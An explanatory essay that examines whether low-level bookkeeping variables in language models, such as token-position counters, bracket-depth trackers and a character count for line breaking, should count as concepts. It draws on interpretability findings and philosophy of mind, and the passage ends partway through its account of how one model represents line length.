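# Whether low-level bookkeeping variables in neural networks count as concepts

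## Position counters, depth trackers and line-length states, and the dispute over them

Researchers have found internal states in language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, that track features of layout such as how far into the document the current word is, how many brackets remain open, and how many characters the current line already holds. Such a state can be called a *bookkeeping variable*, an internal quantity that tracks position, length or depth so that other computations can use it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, have not settled whether these variables are concepts in the sense that a person's idea of a bird or a bracket is, partly because of how the models work and partly because of how the word "concept" is used.

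### Tokens, features and probes

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model receives each token as a number, its index in a fixed vocabulary, so the input doesn't include the token's spelling or length. For each token, a transformer (the kind of network behind most current language models) keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer this list holds little more than the token's identity, and by the last layer the model can use it to predict the next token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current token's list.

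A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's internal activity that responds to some property of the input or of the upcoming output. Researchers often look for features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds this activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the model's activity. An intervention changes an internal state while the model runs, to see what the model's behaviour depends on. Ablation is an intervention that removes the state altogether. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that probes and interventions support different claims. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. They cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), who got probes to fit randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues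 (2021), who found that the ease of probing for a property did not correlate with its importance to the model's task. An intervention that changes the output shows that the state matters, at least on the inputs tested, though other states may do the same job.

### Three bookkeeping variables

The clearest example is a counter for token position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and correlated each feature's strength with the distance from the start of the text, from the last line break and from the last full stop. A distinct group of features correlated strongly with each distance. The sentence and paragraph counters appear mainly before the tenth layer, while counters for the whole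 text appear throughout. The paragraph counters did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had added purely for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries rather than newline characters. Such counts help the model predict the next token because, for example, a full stop is much more likely twenty words into a sentence than two words in.

Many current models use a scheme called RoPE, which gives them only the relative distance between pairs of tokens, yet their attention patterns still vary with a token's absolute position in the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to two causes. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the sum that normalises its attention scores depends on how many tokens came before. The first token in the text can attend only to itself,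 which gives it a fixed, distinctive pattern that later tokens pick up.

A model that receives a position code from the start may still rework it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a group of attention heads that take a code mixing position with token identity and rewrite the position into separate directions of the residual stream, which carry almost no information about the token. Ablating this rewritten copy but not the original raised the model's prediction error by 0.0117 nats, a small increase but 38 times the effect of the control ablations. This suggests that later parts of the network rely on the rewritten copy.

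Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a more specialised variable that tracks bracket depth. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which left so few connections that a person can trace them. In one task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. The token just before the choice doesn't help, and the circuit ignores it. A detector responds to every opening bracket, and an attention head averages that response over the text so far and writes the result into a single slot of the residual stream. The size of this number represents the nesting depth. A second head converts it into a yes-or-no signal, and a "yes" makes the model output the double bracket.

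Most of the dispute is about the line-length state. Source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's running example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten more, so the model should predict a line break. To do so, it needs the number of characters since the last line break, the line width, and the length of a word it has not yet written. The input doesn't supply these directly, since tokens don't include character counts and nothing marks the margin. The model works them out and holds them in separate internal states.

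Line-breaking is a basic skill for language models. Gurnee and colleagues cite Michaud and colleagues, who earlier sorted the abilities of a model with only 70 million parameters into clusters and found line-breaking among the top 400. Line-length tracking also predates the current architecture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers inspecting recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked line lengths, quotation marks and brackets.

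### Machinery or concepts

One argument for treating these variables as machinery rather than concepts starts from human reading. A reader's eyes jump from word to word and swing back at the end of each line, so some system in the brain must register distances to steer them. The states that register these distances are subpersonal, meaning they belong to a part of the reader's machinery, while the reader's thoughts are about the story. On this view, the model's character count likewise supports thought without being part of it, because it times the line breaks but is not part of what the sentences are about.

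The opposing view is that the character count is a concept because of the properties of the state itself. The count is abstract, since 42 characters of a sonnet and 42 characters of a court ruling put the model into much the same state although the words have nothing in common. The model's behaviour depends on the count, which also has a description anyone can understand, "characters since the last line break". Researchers call a direction that responds to dogs the model's concept of a dog on the same grounds, so on this view it would be arbitrary to refuse the word here because the subject matter is dull.

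If the second view is right, a model's concepts include many running tallies that human readers have no use for, and anyone who claims that models think in human terms has to account for them. If the first view is right, that claim can be true despite the tallies, but a researcher who finds a feature with a clear English description has not necessarily found a concept.

### How interpretability papers use the word

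The literature supports both sides, sometimes within one paper. Gurnee and colleagues introduce their account of line-breaking by saying that the model combines features for "different concepts it needs to track", and they list the character count first. Yet they frame the whole study as one of perception. They compare the counting features to place cells, the neurons in a mouse's brain that respond to its location, and they suggest thinking of a model's early layers as the part that sees the text. On most accounts, seeing happens before one applies concepts, or at least alongside it.

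A similar ambiguity appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on the model's counterpart to thoughts that a person can report. Its introduction describes a model's internal states as built from vectors for "specific concepts", and it counts line length among them, ranking these concepts from "low-level bookkeeping", such as the length of a line, up to the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation and the awareness of being in a test. The paper then identifies the J-space, the small part of a model's activity that is poised to be put into words, and reports that the features outside it are mostly syntactic and bookkeeping ones, though a line's length can enter the J-space when a question calls for it. Sun and colleagues distinguish "structural" features such as position counters, which are common in early layers, from the "semantic" features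 that follow in the middle layers.

Other papers settle the matter by definition, apparently without meaning to. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which presents a method for labelling features, also assumes that features correspond to concepts and leaves open only which concept each one corresponds to. Under such a definition, if there is a feature for the character count, there is also a concept of it. Gao and colleagues do the same in passing when they list "depth of list nesting" among the simple concepts their neurons stand for.

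Barez and colleagues define concepts more carefully, but the character count easily meets their definition too. They count as a concept any "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise in more than one context, whether or not people have a name for it, and as a feature any representation of a concept that people can interpret. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept more narrowly, as a hidden variable behind the text whose values are "semantic" attributes a person can interpret, such as tense, sentiment or topic. It is less clear whether line width fits this definition. Line width helps determine the text because it affects where the breaks fall, but a width of 50 is hardly a semantic attribute in the ordinary sense, even though the paper's examples include syntactic role.

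The meaning of "feature" is no more settled. Joshi and colleagues find the word used for single neurons, directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and parts of a circuit, and they attribute these four uses to real disagreement about the level at which to analyse a network. They define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the model's activity, and treat whether it means anything as a separate question that needs evidence. That definition is more useful here because someone can find a line-length feature without having found a concept. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) call bracket depth, indentation and position in a table "ordinal variables", a similarly neutral term for quantities whose values come in an order.

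### A loose sense and a strict one

Most of these usages share a loose sense of "concept" as any property that a model represents internally and uses. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben gives this sense a testable form in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He says machine-learning researchers are vague about what it means to represent a concept, and proposes two conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction. The concept counts as a human one if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

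Typesetters use and discuss line length, so it meets the last requirement. Probes and interventions can test the other two, and Gurnee and colleagues report results from both for the character count. There is therefore little dispute left over whether the line-length state is a concept in the loose sense.

Freiesleben explicitly says, however, that he means representation in the way that the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, not in the way that a thought represents its object. He also mentions that concepts combine with one another, but sets that aside. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which reports many features whose automatic labels don't match their behaviour, adopts his conditions and adds that a feature should work in the model's computation in a way analogous to how people use the concept.

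That demand points towards the strict sense, in which a concept is a representation that a thinker can freely combine with others and use in reasoning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* describes concepts as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts" and gives the example of the thought that birds fly, which combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying. The strict sense does not require the thoughts to be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) treats it as fairly uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, and so matter to inference, memory and decision-making, but says that almost everything else about them is disputed. Gareth Evans's generality constraint is the best-known attempt to make the requirement of free combination exact. Under it, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also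 think "a is G".

An intermediate category between the two senses is possible. Freiesleben reports a proposal by Boge (2023) that neural networks develop "functional concept proxies", states that play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its connections to other concepts. A character count that a network could use only to time line breaks might not qualify even as a proxy.

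The strict sense requires that the model be able to use the counter itself in other reasoning, such as comparing two lines or answering a question about the count. Whether the model understands line length is an easier question. A model that can write a sensible paragraph about typewriter margins has some grasp of line length by ordinary standards, but it may not write that paragraph using the state that times its own line breaks. Similarly, an ophthalmologist may know a great deal about eye movements without using that knowledge to steer her own eyes.

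## Philosophical tests for telling a concept from machinery

Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have proposed tests for concepts that range from loose to strict, though none was designed for line breaking. A single example, the thought "this line is 42 characters long", is enough to compare them. A typesetter can clearly have this thought, but whether a language model's character count amounts to the same thought, or to part of it, depends on the test.

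### Causes and effects

The loosest test comes from work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from the intuition that a concept is something one can vary while keeping everything else fixed. One can change a sentence's language, for instance, without changing the gender of the person it describes. More exactly, they define a concept as a hidden variable that is caused by the context and is a cause of the output. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "French rather than English" and "Russian rather than English" are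 not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

Park and colleagues connect this idea mathematically to probes and interventions. A language model turns the context *x* into a vector λ(*x*), has another vector γ(*y*) for each word *y* in its vocabulary, and gives *y* a probability proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)). Suppose that the steps from γ("king") to γ("queen"), from γ("man") to γ("woman"), and so on for all such pairs, point in the same direction *g*. Park and colleagues prove that the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then a positive multiple of λ(*x*)·*g*, which has the form of a linear probe for gender. They define a second direction from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", and prove that adding it to λ(*x*) makes the female word more likely without changing the odds between French and English. They found such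 directions for a variety of concepts in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

The character count meets the informal definition if the earlier text sets it and the output depends on it. In the example from Gurnee and colleagues, the line already has 42 characters, so "aluminum" doesn't fit before the margin at 50. Lowering the model's count to 20 and changing nothing else should make it write the word instead of a line break. If the model still breaks the line there, or if it also changes the subject, the count doesn't meet the definition.

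The formal definition fits the character count less well. For simplicity, Park and colleagues assume that a concept has two values and that its value can be read from the output. A reader can tell from the word "king" that the monarch is a man, but can't tell from "aluminum" whether 12 characters or 30 came before it. The proofs therefore suit a yes-or-no variable such as "the next word fits" better than they suit the count. The count also isn't fully separable from the line width, since text wrapped at 50 characters has no lines of 60.

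Researchers use the linear representation hypothesis in several ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that some papers invoke it mainly to justify linear methods such as probes. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate all the values of a concept even though no consistent direction leads from one value to another. For a counter, this is the most important distinction. A probe might tell 42 characters from 43, and 12 from 13, even if each extra character moved the state in a different direction. Inputs would still cause such a count and outputs would still depend on it, but its format would be awkward.

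A successful probe would not settle whether the model uses the count. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the case to a pond. An observer might work out a word from the ripples its letters made, but the pond does not represent the word. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a system to represent something: a state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that survives small disturbances, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Information here is mutual information, *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*z*), the amount by which knowing *z* reduces the uncertainty about *R*. Carrying information is a weak condition by itself. A map of Toronto carries information about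 the ink at the printing works, but it represents only the streets, because nobody navigates by the ink. Similarly, a model's activations probably carry information about the number of vowels in a line, because longer lines have more of them, but the model doesn't represent the vowels unless it uses that information.

Yetman leaves open whether representations of this kind are concepts, with good reason. If a concept is only something that inputs cause and outputs depend on, it is hard to think of a working part of any machine that would not count as one. The metal strip in an old thermostat, for example, bends with the temperature, and the heating depends on the bend.

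### Abstraction beyond perception

Researchers who study animals usually require more than this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they often ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, or whether it can learn an abstract relation such as same versus different. The representation behind the behaviour should go beyond what the animal can represent perceptually. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, draws a similar line in human infants, arguing that their innate representations include conceptual ones as well as sensory and perceptual ones.

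Evidence that a model has a thought about the line's length would be a state that stays the same across 42 characters of prose, of computer code and of Finnish. Separate states for each kind of text would count against it. So would a state that tracked the number of tokens, which the model gets with almost no computation, instead of the number of characters, which it has to work out.

Nobody has a settled account of what a language model perceives. If it perceives only the identities of its tokens, then nearly everything it represents goes beyond perception, including the spelling of "cat". But human perception also contains more than the senses receive. We see depth, for example, even though the retina does not register it directly and the early visual system works it out from the difference between the two eyes' images. The count could be perceptual in the same way, as Gurnee and colleagues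 suggest when they compare a model's early layers to a system for seeing text.

English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as distinct categories, although many slightly different sounds fall under each. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this case to show that not every categorical representation is a concept, since a person can hear an /r/ without having a representation of /r/ to think with. Similarly, a character count that generalised perfectly across texts might still not be a concept.

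### Free recombination

Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), also applies to relations. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Meeting the constraint is evidence that a thought has parts. If a creature could represent Anji loving Bryce but not anyone else loving anyone, its state might be a single unstructured signal.

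The thought "This line is 42 characters long" combines at least a subject, a number and a unit of measurement. A thinker who grasps these parts can also think that the line above is 42 characters long, that this line is 50 characters long, that this word has nine characters, and that this line is in French. A state that lasts only until the line break and is used only to decide when to break the line fails this test of recombination. To pass, the model would have to apply the same representation of the count to other lines, or combine the same representation of "this line" with other properties.

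*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that could show this directly. It analyses a network's internal vectors as combinations of fillers, such as the word "doctor", and roles, such as the subject of the sentence. The formula binds each filler vector *f* to its role vector *r* with a product (⊗), sums the bound pairs, and applies a linear transformation: *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*. Replacing a network's own vectors with ones from this formula left its behaviour largely unchanged. When the researchers moved "clever" from the subject to the object in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked for sentences in which it was.

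In these terms, the question is whether the model represents the count by binding a general filler, 42, to a role, the length of the current line, or by using a single indivisible state for "line length 42". McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models generally use indivisible states, because a model would need a separate one for every pairing of a word with a position. This argument is weaker for line lengths, because a few hundred states would cover nearly every line a model reads. They tested arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, so their results make it likely that models can recombine representations in general, but don't show that a model can do this with its line count.

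### How much recombination is enough

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the full constraint is too strict. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he grants that human thought meets it, but only because people can suppose things at will, as when a child supposes that a banana is a telephone and pretends to call Grandma. He takes this ability to be a late product of evolution, useful only to creatures that could already form beliefs and make plans, so it can't be what makes thought possible. He proposes a weaker constraint, on which a creature that thinks *Fa* must be able to think *Fb* for some other *b* and *Ga* for some other *G*, but its concepts need not all combine with one another.

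Even this version excludes some animals. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, describes the Australian digger wasp, which protects her eggs by building a tower with a bell on top. She switches from the tower to the bell once the tower is three of her own body lengths high, and Carruthers asks whether she therefore has the concept *three body lengths*. A model that ends a line at 50 characters and starts the next is a close parallel. In *Invertebrate Minds* he treats the wasp as a likely case of perception without thought, since a simple stopping rule ends each stage of her work. She cannot manage a minor repair, and she does not adjust when an experimenter makes the tower useless by burying it in sand.

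An animal that keeps a running tally can still have a mind. The Tunisian desert ant finds its way home by dead reckoning. Each time it turns, it combines the direction and estimated distance of the stretch just covered with those of earlier stretches to work out its position relative to the nest. This is much like counting characters since the last line break. Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, argues that ants and bees have minds, but he requires such representations to serve as beliefs, which interact with desires to select an action, instead of merely steering a fixed routine.

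Carruthers's best evidence concerns honeybees. Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them at random points away from the hive, and followed them by radar. The bees first flew the course they had been about to take, then circled, and then flew straight to the hive or to the feeder and on to the hive. Carruthers argues that to reach the feeder, they must have worked out a new course from whatever landmark they recognised. In another experiment, bees ignored a dance that advertised food on a boat in the middle of a lake, but more and more of them flew out as the experimenters moved the boat closer to the far shore. Other researchers later obtained the same result by accident. Carruthers infers that bees use the same information about places when they forage, return home, dance and evaluate other bees' dances, since a separate mechanism for each would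 have to repeat the same demanding computations.

A character count resembles the wasp's measurement if the model uses it only to decide where to break a line. It would be more like a bee's knowledge of a place if the model also used it to centre a heading, line up a column and say which of two lines is longer, and if a single intervention on the count shifted all of these together. The weaker constraint, which requires only some recombination, may be too easy to satisfy. A circuit that held the current length and the maximum width on the same scale could already meet it by representing "this line is 42 long", "lines are 42 wide" and "lines are 50 wide". Carruthers would presumably still exclude such a circuit, because nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

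Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, also denies that bees have concepts, arguing that they satisfy neither the generality constraint nor the requirements for saying which concepts a creature has. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) objects to Carruthers's picture of a mind made up of many specialised modules, arguing that concepts must be able to combine whatever they are about and that modules prevent this. A transformer is less divided than such a mind in one respect, because every layer reads from the same residual stream. This makes the count available to the rest of the network, though it doesn't follow that anything besides the line-breaking circuit uses it.

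### Reasoning and deliberation

Many psychologists and philosophers hold that, to be a concept, a representation must be of a kind that can figure in cognition, which for creatures that deliberate means conscious deliberation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists length and numbers among the things people have concepts of, so the subject matter can be mundane. A concept can also be used for routine work, because the same entry allows that concepts may appear in perception, or as labels on a mental map, as well as in thought. The character count could therefore be a concept even if the model routinely uses it to time line breaks, provided that the model could also think with it.

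One could test whether a model uses its internal count of line length in its reasoning by asking it whether the current line is longer than the one above, then changing the count and asking again. If the answer changes to match, the model is using the count in its reasoning. If the line breaks move but the answer stays the same, the model is getting its answer some other way, perhaps by spelling out the line and counting again.

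A positive result would still be open to two interpretations, because a model might copy its count into another format whenever a question requires it. Similarly, a linguist writing about /r/ may use a different representation from the one she uses to hear it. One could say that the counter temporarily became a concept, or that it supplied a concept with its value. The second description seems better if the model can use the copy in kinds of reasoning where it can't use the original.

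### The case for machinery

Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels in 1969. *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction* (Drayson, 2024) explains that we say a person recognises a painting or prefers Mexican food, but scientists also describe parts of the brain this way, for example when they say that the early visual system judges depth. Some philosophers call this a fallacy because they think only whole people can judge. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that this likeness justifies extending the words to them. Under this distinction, the whole model wraps text at 50 characters, while a part of it holds a count of 42.

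The scheme needs something to play the role of the person. Drayson reports that some philosophers reserve the personal level for rational, responsible agents, which rules out infants and artificial systems, but that most cognitive scientists mean only an individual or a whole cognitive system. The scheme also needs a way to decide what belongs to the whole. Awareness is a poor criterion, because we credit English speakers with the ability to say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", although most don't know they are following a rule. An alternative is integration into behaviour, but this requires deciding how much integration is enough. The count is fully integrated into one small piece of behaviour, so only a lenient standard would make it the model's own.

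Stephen Stich's 1978 notion of a subdoxastic ("below belief") state is more precise. Unlike beliefs, such states are outside the thinker's awareness and cut off from general inference. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six can combine this with beliefs about buses or the weather, but the states behind a speaker's grammar help to form sentences and do little else. In a language model, isolation from inference is much easier to test than awareness, because researchers can intervene on a state and see which answers change, while there is no agreement on what awareness in a model would be. The character count does enter an inference of sorts, since a line of 42 characters, a maximum width of 50 and a next word of ten characters lead to a line break. A defender of the machinery view can accept this, because Stich's distinction depends on whether the count is available outside the line-breaking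 system.

A state that is cut off in this way can still be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) starts from the widely held principle that one should describe a thinker's beliefs using only concepts that the thinker has. For example, one shouldn't describe someone's belief that the car is in the driveway in terms of particle physics, even though particles make the belief true. Defenders of nonconceptual content hold that the principle fails for some states, including perceptions and the subpersonal states of early vision. Evans himself thought that perception supplies nonconceptual information, which becomes conscious when it reaches a system that reasons and applies concepts. José Luis Bermúdez argued that a creature with no concepts at all could have such states, and Christopher Peacocke at first disagreed but later accepted this.

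On the state view, the count may have the content "this line is 42 characters long", but a model can be in that state without having the concepts of a line, a character or 42. On the content view, the count has a different kind of content from a thought, perhaps closer to a perceived distance than to a number. Some philosophers argue that the state view implies the content view, because a state's content should reflect how the creature apprehends the world, and a creature without the concepts cannot apprehend it in those terms. On either view, the count can represent the line's length without being a concept in the strict sense.

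### Replies to the machinery view

The count could be subpersonal and still be a concept. Drayson points out that personal and subpersonal explanations can describe the same thing, as classical and statistical mechanics can describe the same system. When a person thinks that birds fly, some state of her brain carries the concept of a bird, and a neuroscientist can describe that state without mentioning the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on concepts quotes Peacocke considering the idea that some subpersonal state must realise a thinker's possession of a concept. He accepts that one could reasonably call the representation involved a "concept", but he prefers to define concepts by what it takes to possess them, partly because there may be concepts that no human will ever acquire. The argument that the count is machinery therefore has to depend on the count being isolated, which is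 an empirical question.

Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, against the more sceptical view that they only behave as if they knew things. Tacit knowledge in this sense lies between explicitly storing a rule and merely conforming to it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so its behaviour alone doesn't show which rule guides it. Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, when several inputs lead to outputs in the same pattern of meaning, a single internal cause must be at work in all of them. Third, those inputs must share some internal property that engages this cause.

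Davies thought neural networks would fail the last constraint, because the pattern for a word such as "coffee" varies with its context. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together for similar inputs to go through the same processing. Her main evidence is work by Meng and colleagues, who found what seemed to be a model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location and changed it to Berlin. The model then answered other questions as if the tower were in Berlin, and mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have affected only one of them.

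A line counter could meet Davies's constraints in the same way. The model would use one count to place line breaks in a contract, a poem and a Python file, and shifting that count would move the breaks in all three. If each type of document needed its own edit, the model would have several narrow habits instead of one piece of tacit knowledge. But the tacit knowledge would be of a rule, such as "start a new line when the next word will not fit", and the count is a value that the rule operates on. Budding also acknowledges that states of tacit knowledge arguably lack conceptual content, that people are often unaware of them, and that they mostly serve special purposes, but she sets these issues aside. These features are nearly the same as those of Stich's subdoxastic states, so one can accept Budding's conclusion and still regard the count as machinery.

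### Is the count "implementation-level"?

Calling the count an implementation-level detail, which is another way to express the machinery view, is a mistake under the best-known scheme of levels, which the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithm it uses to solve it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. For line-breaking, the problem is to put a break before any word that would cross the margin. The algorithm keeps a count, infers a width, and compares the space left with the length of the next word. Weights and attention heads implement these steps, and computer chips implement the weights and attention heads.

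The count is thus a step in the algorithm. Yetman places representation-based explanations of language models at roughly the algorithmic level, because they describe how rules use internal information to get from input to output. Recurrent networks from 2015 and 2016 also had neurons that tracked line length, though they lacked transformer-style attention heads. Networks can therefore implement such a variable in quite different ways, which also suggests that it belongs to the algorithm. This does not make the count a concept, because a model's representation of birds and the carried digit in long addition are both parts of algorithms too.

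In ordinary use, "implementation-level" may just mean "subordinate". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms as nested, so that a simple step in one explanation has a mechanism of its own in the next, and no level is privileged as the real one. Wrapping the lines is a detail of writing a letter, and the count is a detail of wrapping the lines. But a subordinate detail can still be a concept, as a cook's idea of a teaspoon is when making a cake.

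### Vehicle, content and the researcher's words

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. Williams and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, so a feature may be a direction in a model's activations or the Golden Gate Bridge. For the character count, the vehicle is a pattern in the residual stream and the content is, roughly, that the line has 42 characters so far.

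Arguments on both sides rely on this ambiguity. Any concept the model might have would also be carried by a pattern of numbers in a network, so being such a pattern doesn't disqualify the count. Nor does people having a concept of what the count represents make the count itself a concept. Depth, for example, is a concept in geometry, but the state that registers depth in the early visual system need not be one.

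The same caution applies to labels. When researchers call a feature "characters since the last line break", the concepts of a character and a line break are theirs. Carruthers similarly argues that we can describe an ape fishing for termites as believing, of the termites in the mound, that they are there, without supposing that she has our concept of a termite or knows that termites are insects. He uses the example to defend animal thought against Donald Davidson, who argued that animals cannot have thoughts because our sentences never fit their states exactly. Even when one of our sentences fits an animal's state very well, as "three body lengths" fits the digger wasp's, the animal may still lack the concepts in the sentence.

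Even if a state represents something, its label can misidentify what it represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things, and the same question applies to a state labeled as a character count. In plain English text in a typewriter font, the number of characters in a line always matches the line's width on the screen, so a state that tracks one tracks the other. Many text editors display each Chinese character two columns wide. In a file that mixed Chinese with English and kept lines to a fixed width on the screen, the two quantities would differ, and researchers could check which one the state followed.

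## How one language model tracks the length of a line

Gurnee and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably the most detailed account of a bookkeeping variable in a working language model. It first appeared in October 2025, with an archival version in January 2026. The study traces the character count from the first layer, where the model has little information beyond the identity of each token, to the final choice between a word and a line break.

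Gurnee and colleagues took a varied collection of prose, removed every line break, and put in new ones so that each line was as long as possible without exceeding a fixed width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to all of them, and by the third line of a text it gave a high probability to line breaks in the right places.

In the aluminum example, the unfinished 42-character line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51 characters, one past the margin. In a second version the atomic number is 50. The unfinished line is just as long, but the next word is now "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. To get both versions right, the model has to combine some chemistry with a measurement of the line.

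The text doesn't state the width. One earlier line has 49 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the width must be between 49 and 52. Each further line can narrow the range.

### Adding up the characters

The count starts from token lengths. A language model learns a starting vector for each token in its vocabulary, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku these vectors carry information about the token's length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages formed a rough circle, with a wobble in a third dimension. Some features in the first layer also respond to overlapping classes of short, medium and long words.

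Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a count. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to one, and outputs a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by the shares. In principle, a single head could count exactly by giving 5% of its attention to each token since the last line break and the rest to the line break itself. If each token contributed an amount proportional to its length and the line break contributed nothing, the output would grow in proportion to the number of characters. However, twenty tokens would use up all of the head's attention, so it could not count beyond them.

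The model uses several heads that cover different distances, and each makes only a rough estimate. One head in the first layer attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line. During this stretch, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters, since three tokens usually come to about 15. It then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output indicates about 40 characters, the length of eight five-character tokens. A correction for token length then shifts the output towards 10 to 35 characters if the tokens the head attends to are short, and above 40 if they are long.

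The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning that their prediction accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and eleven heads from the two layers together reach an R² of 0.97.

The model begins with roughly the number of tokens times the average length of a token, and then corrects this estimate. The correction matters for the test of abstraction because a state that tracked only tokens would be a poor candidate for a thought about characters. With the correction, the state does track characters, though not exactly. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the count after these two layers, the typical error was about 5 characters. The model's state at this stage is more like a typesetter's judgement by eye that a line has reached 40 or so characters than the exact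 thought "42 characters". That fits the philosophical view that such states have a different kind of content from thoughts, although people also have thoughts about rough distances.

### A curve in six dimensions

The model does not store its count along a single direction, with longer lines further out, although that would be the simplest way to do it. A linear probe, which looks for such a direction, still gave an R² of 0.985 after the first two layers.

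Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal state over all the tokens at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, like a coiled spring. Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among the averages, so the curve takes up only a small part of the residual stream. The linear probe works despite the twisting because a coil advances along its axis as it turns, and the probe can measure how far it has advanced.

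The coil keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in few dimensions. On a straight line, the model would have to place 150 counts either far apart, which requires very large numbers for the high counts, or so close together that noise would blur 42 into 43. Large numbers don't help much, because transformers repeatedly rescale their internal states. Giving every count its own dimension would avoid the blurring but take 150 dimensions.

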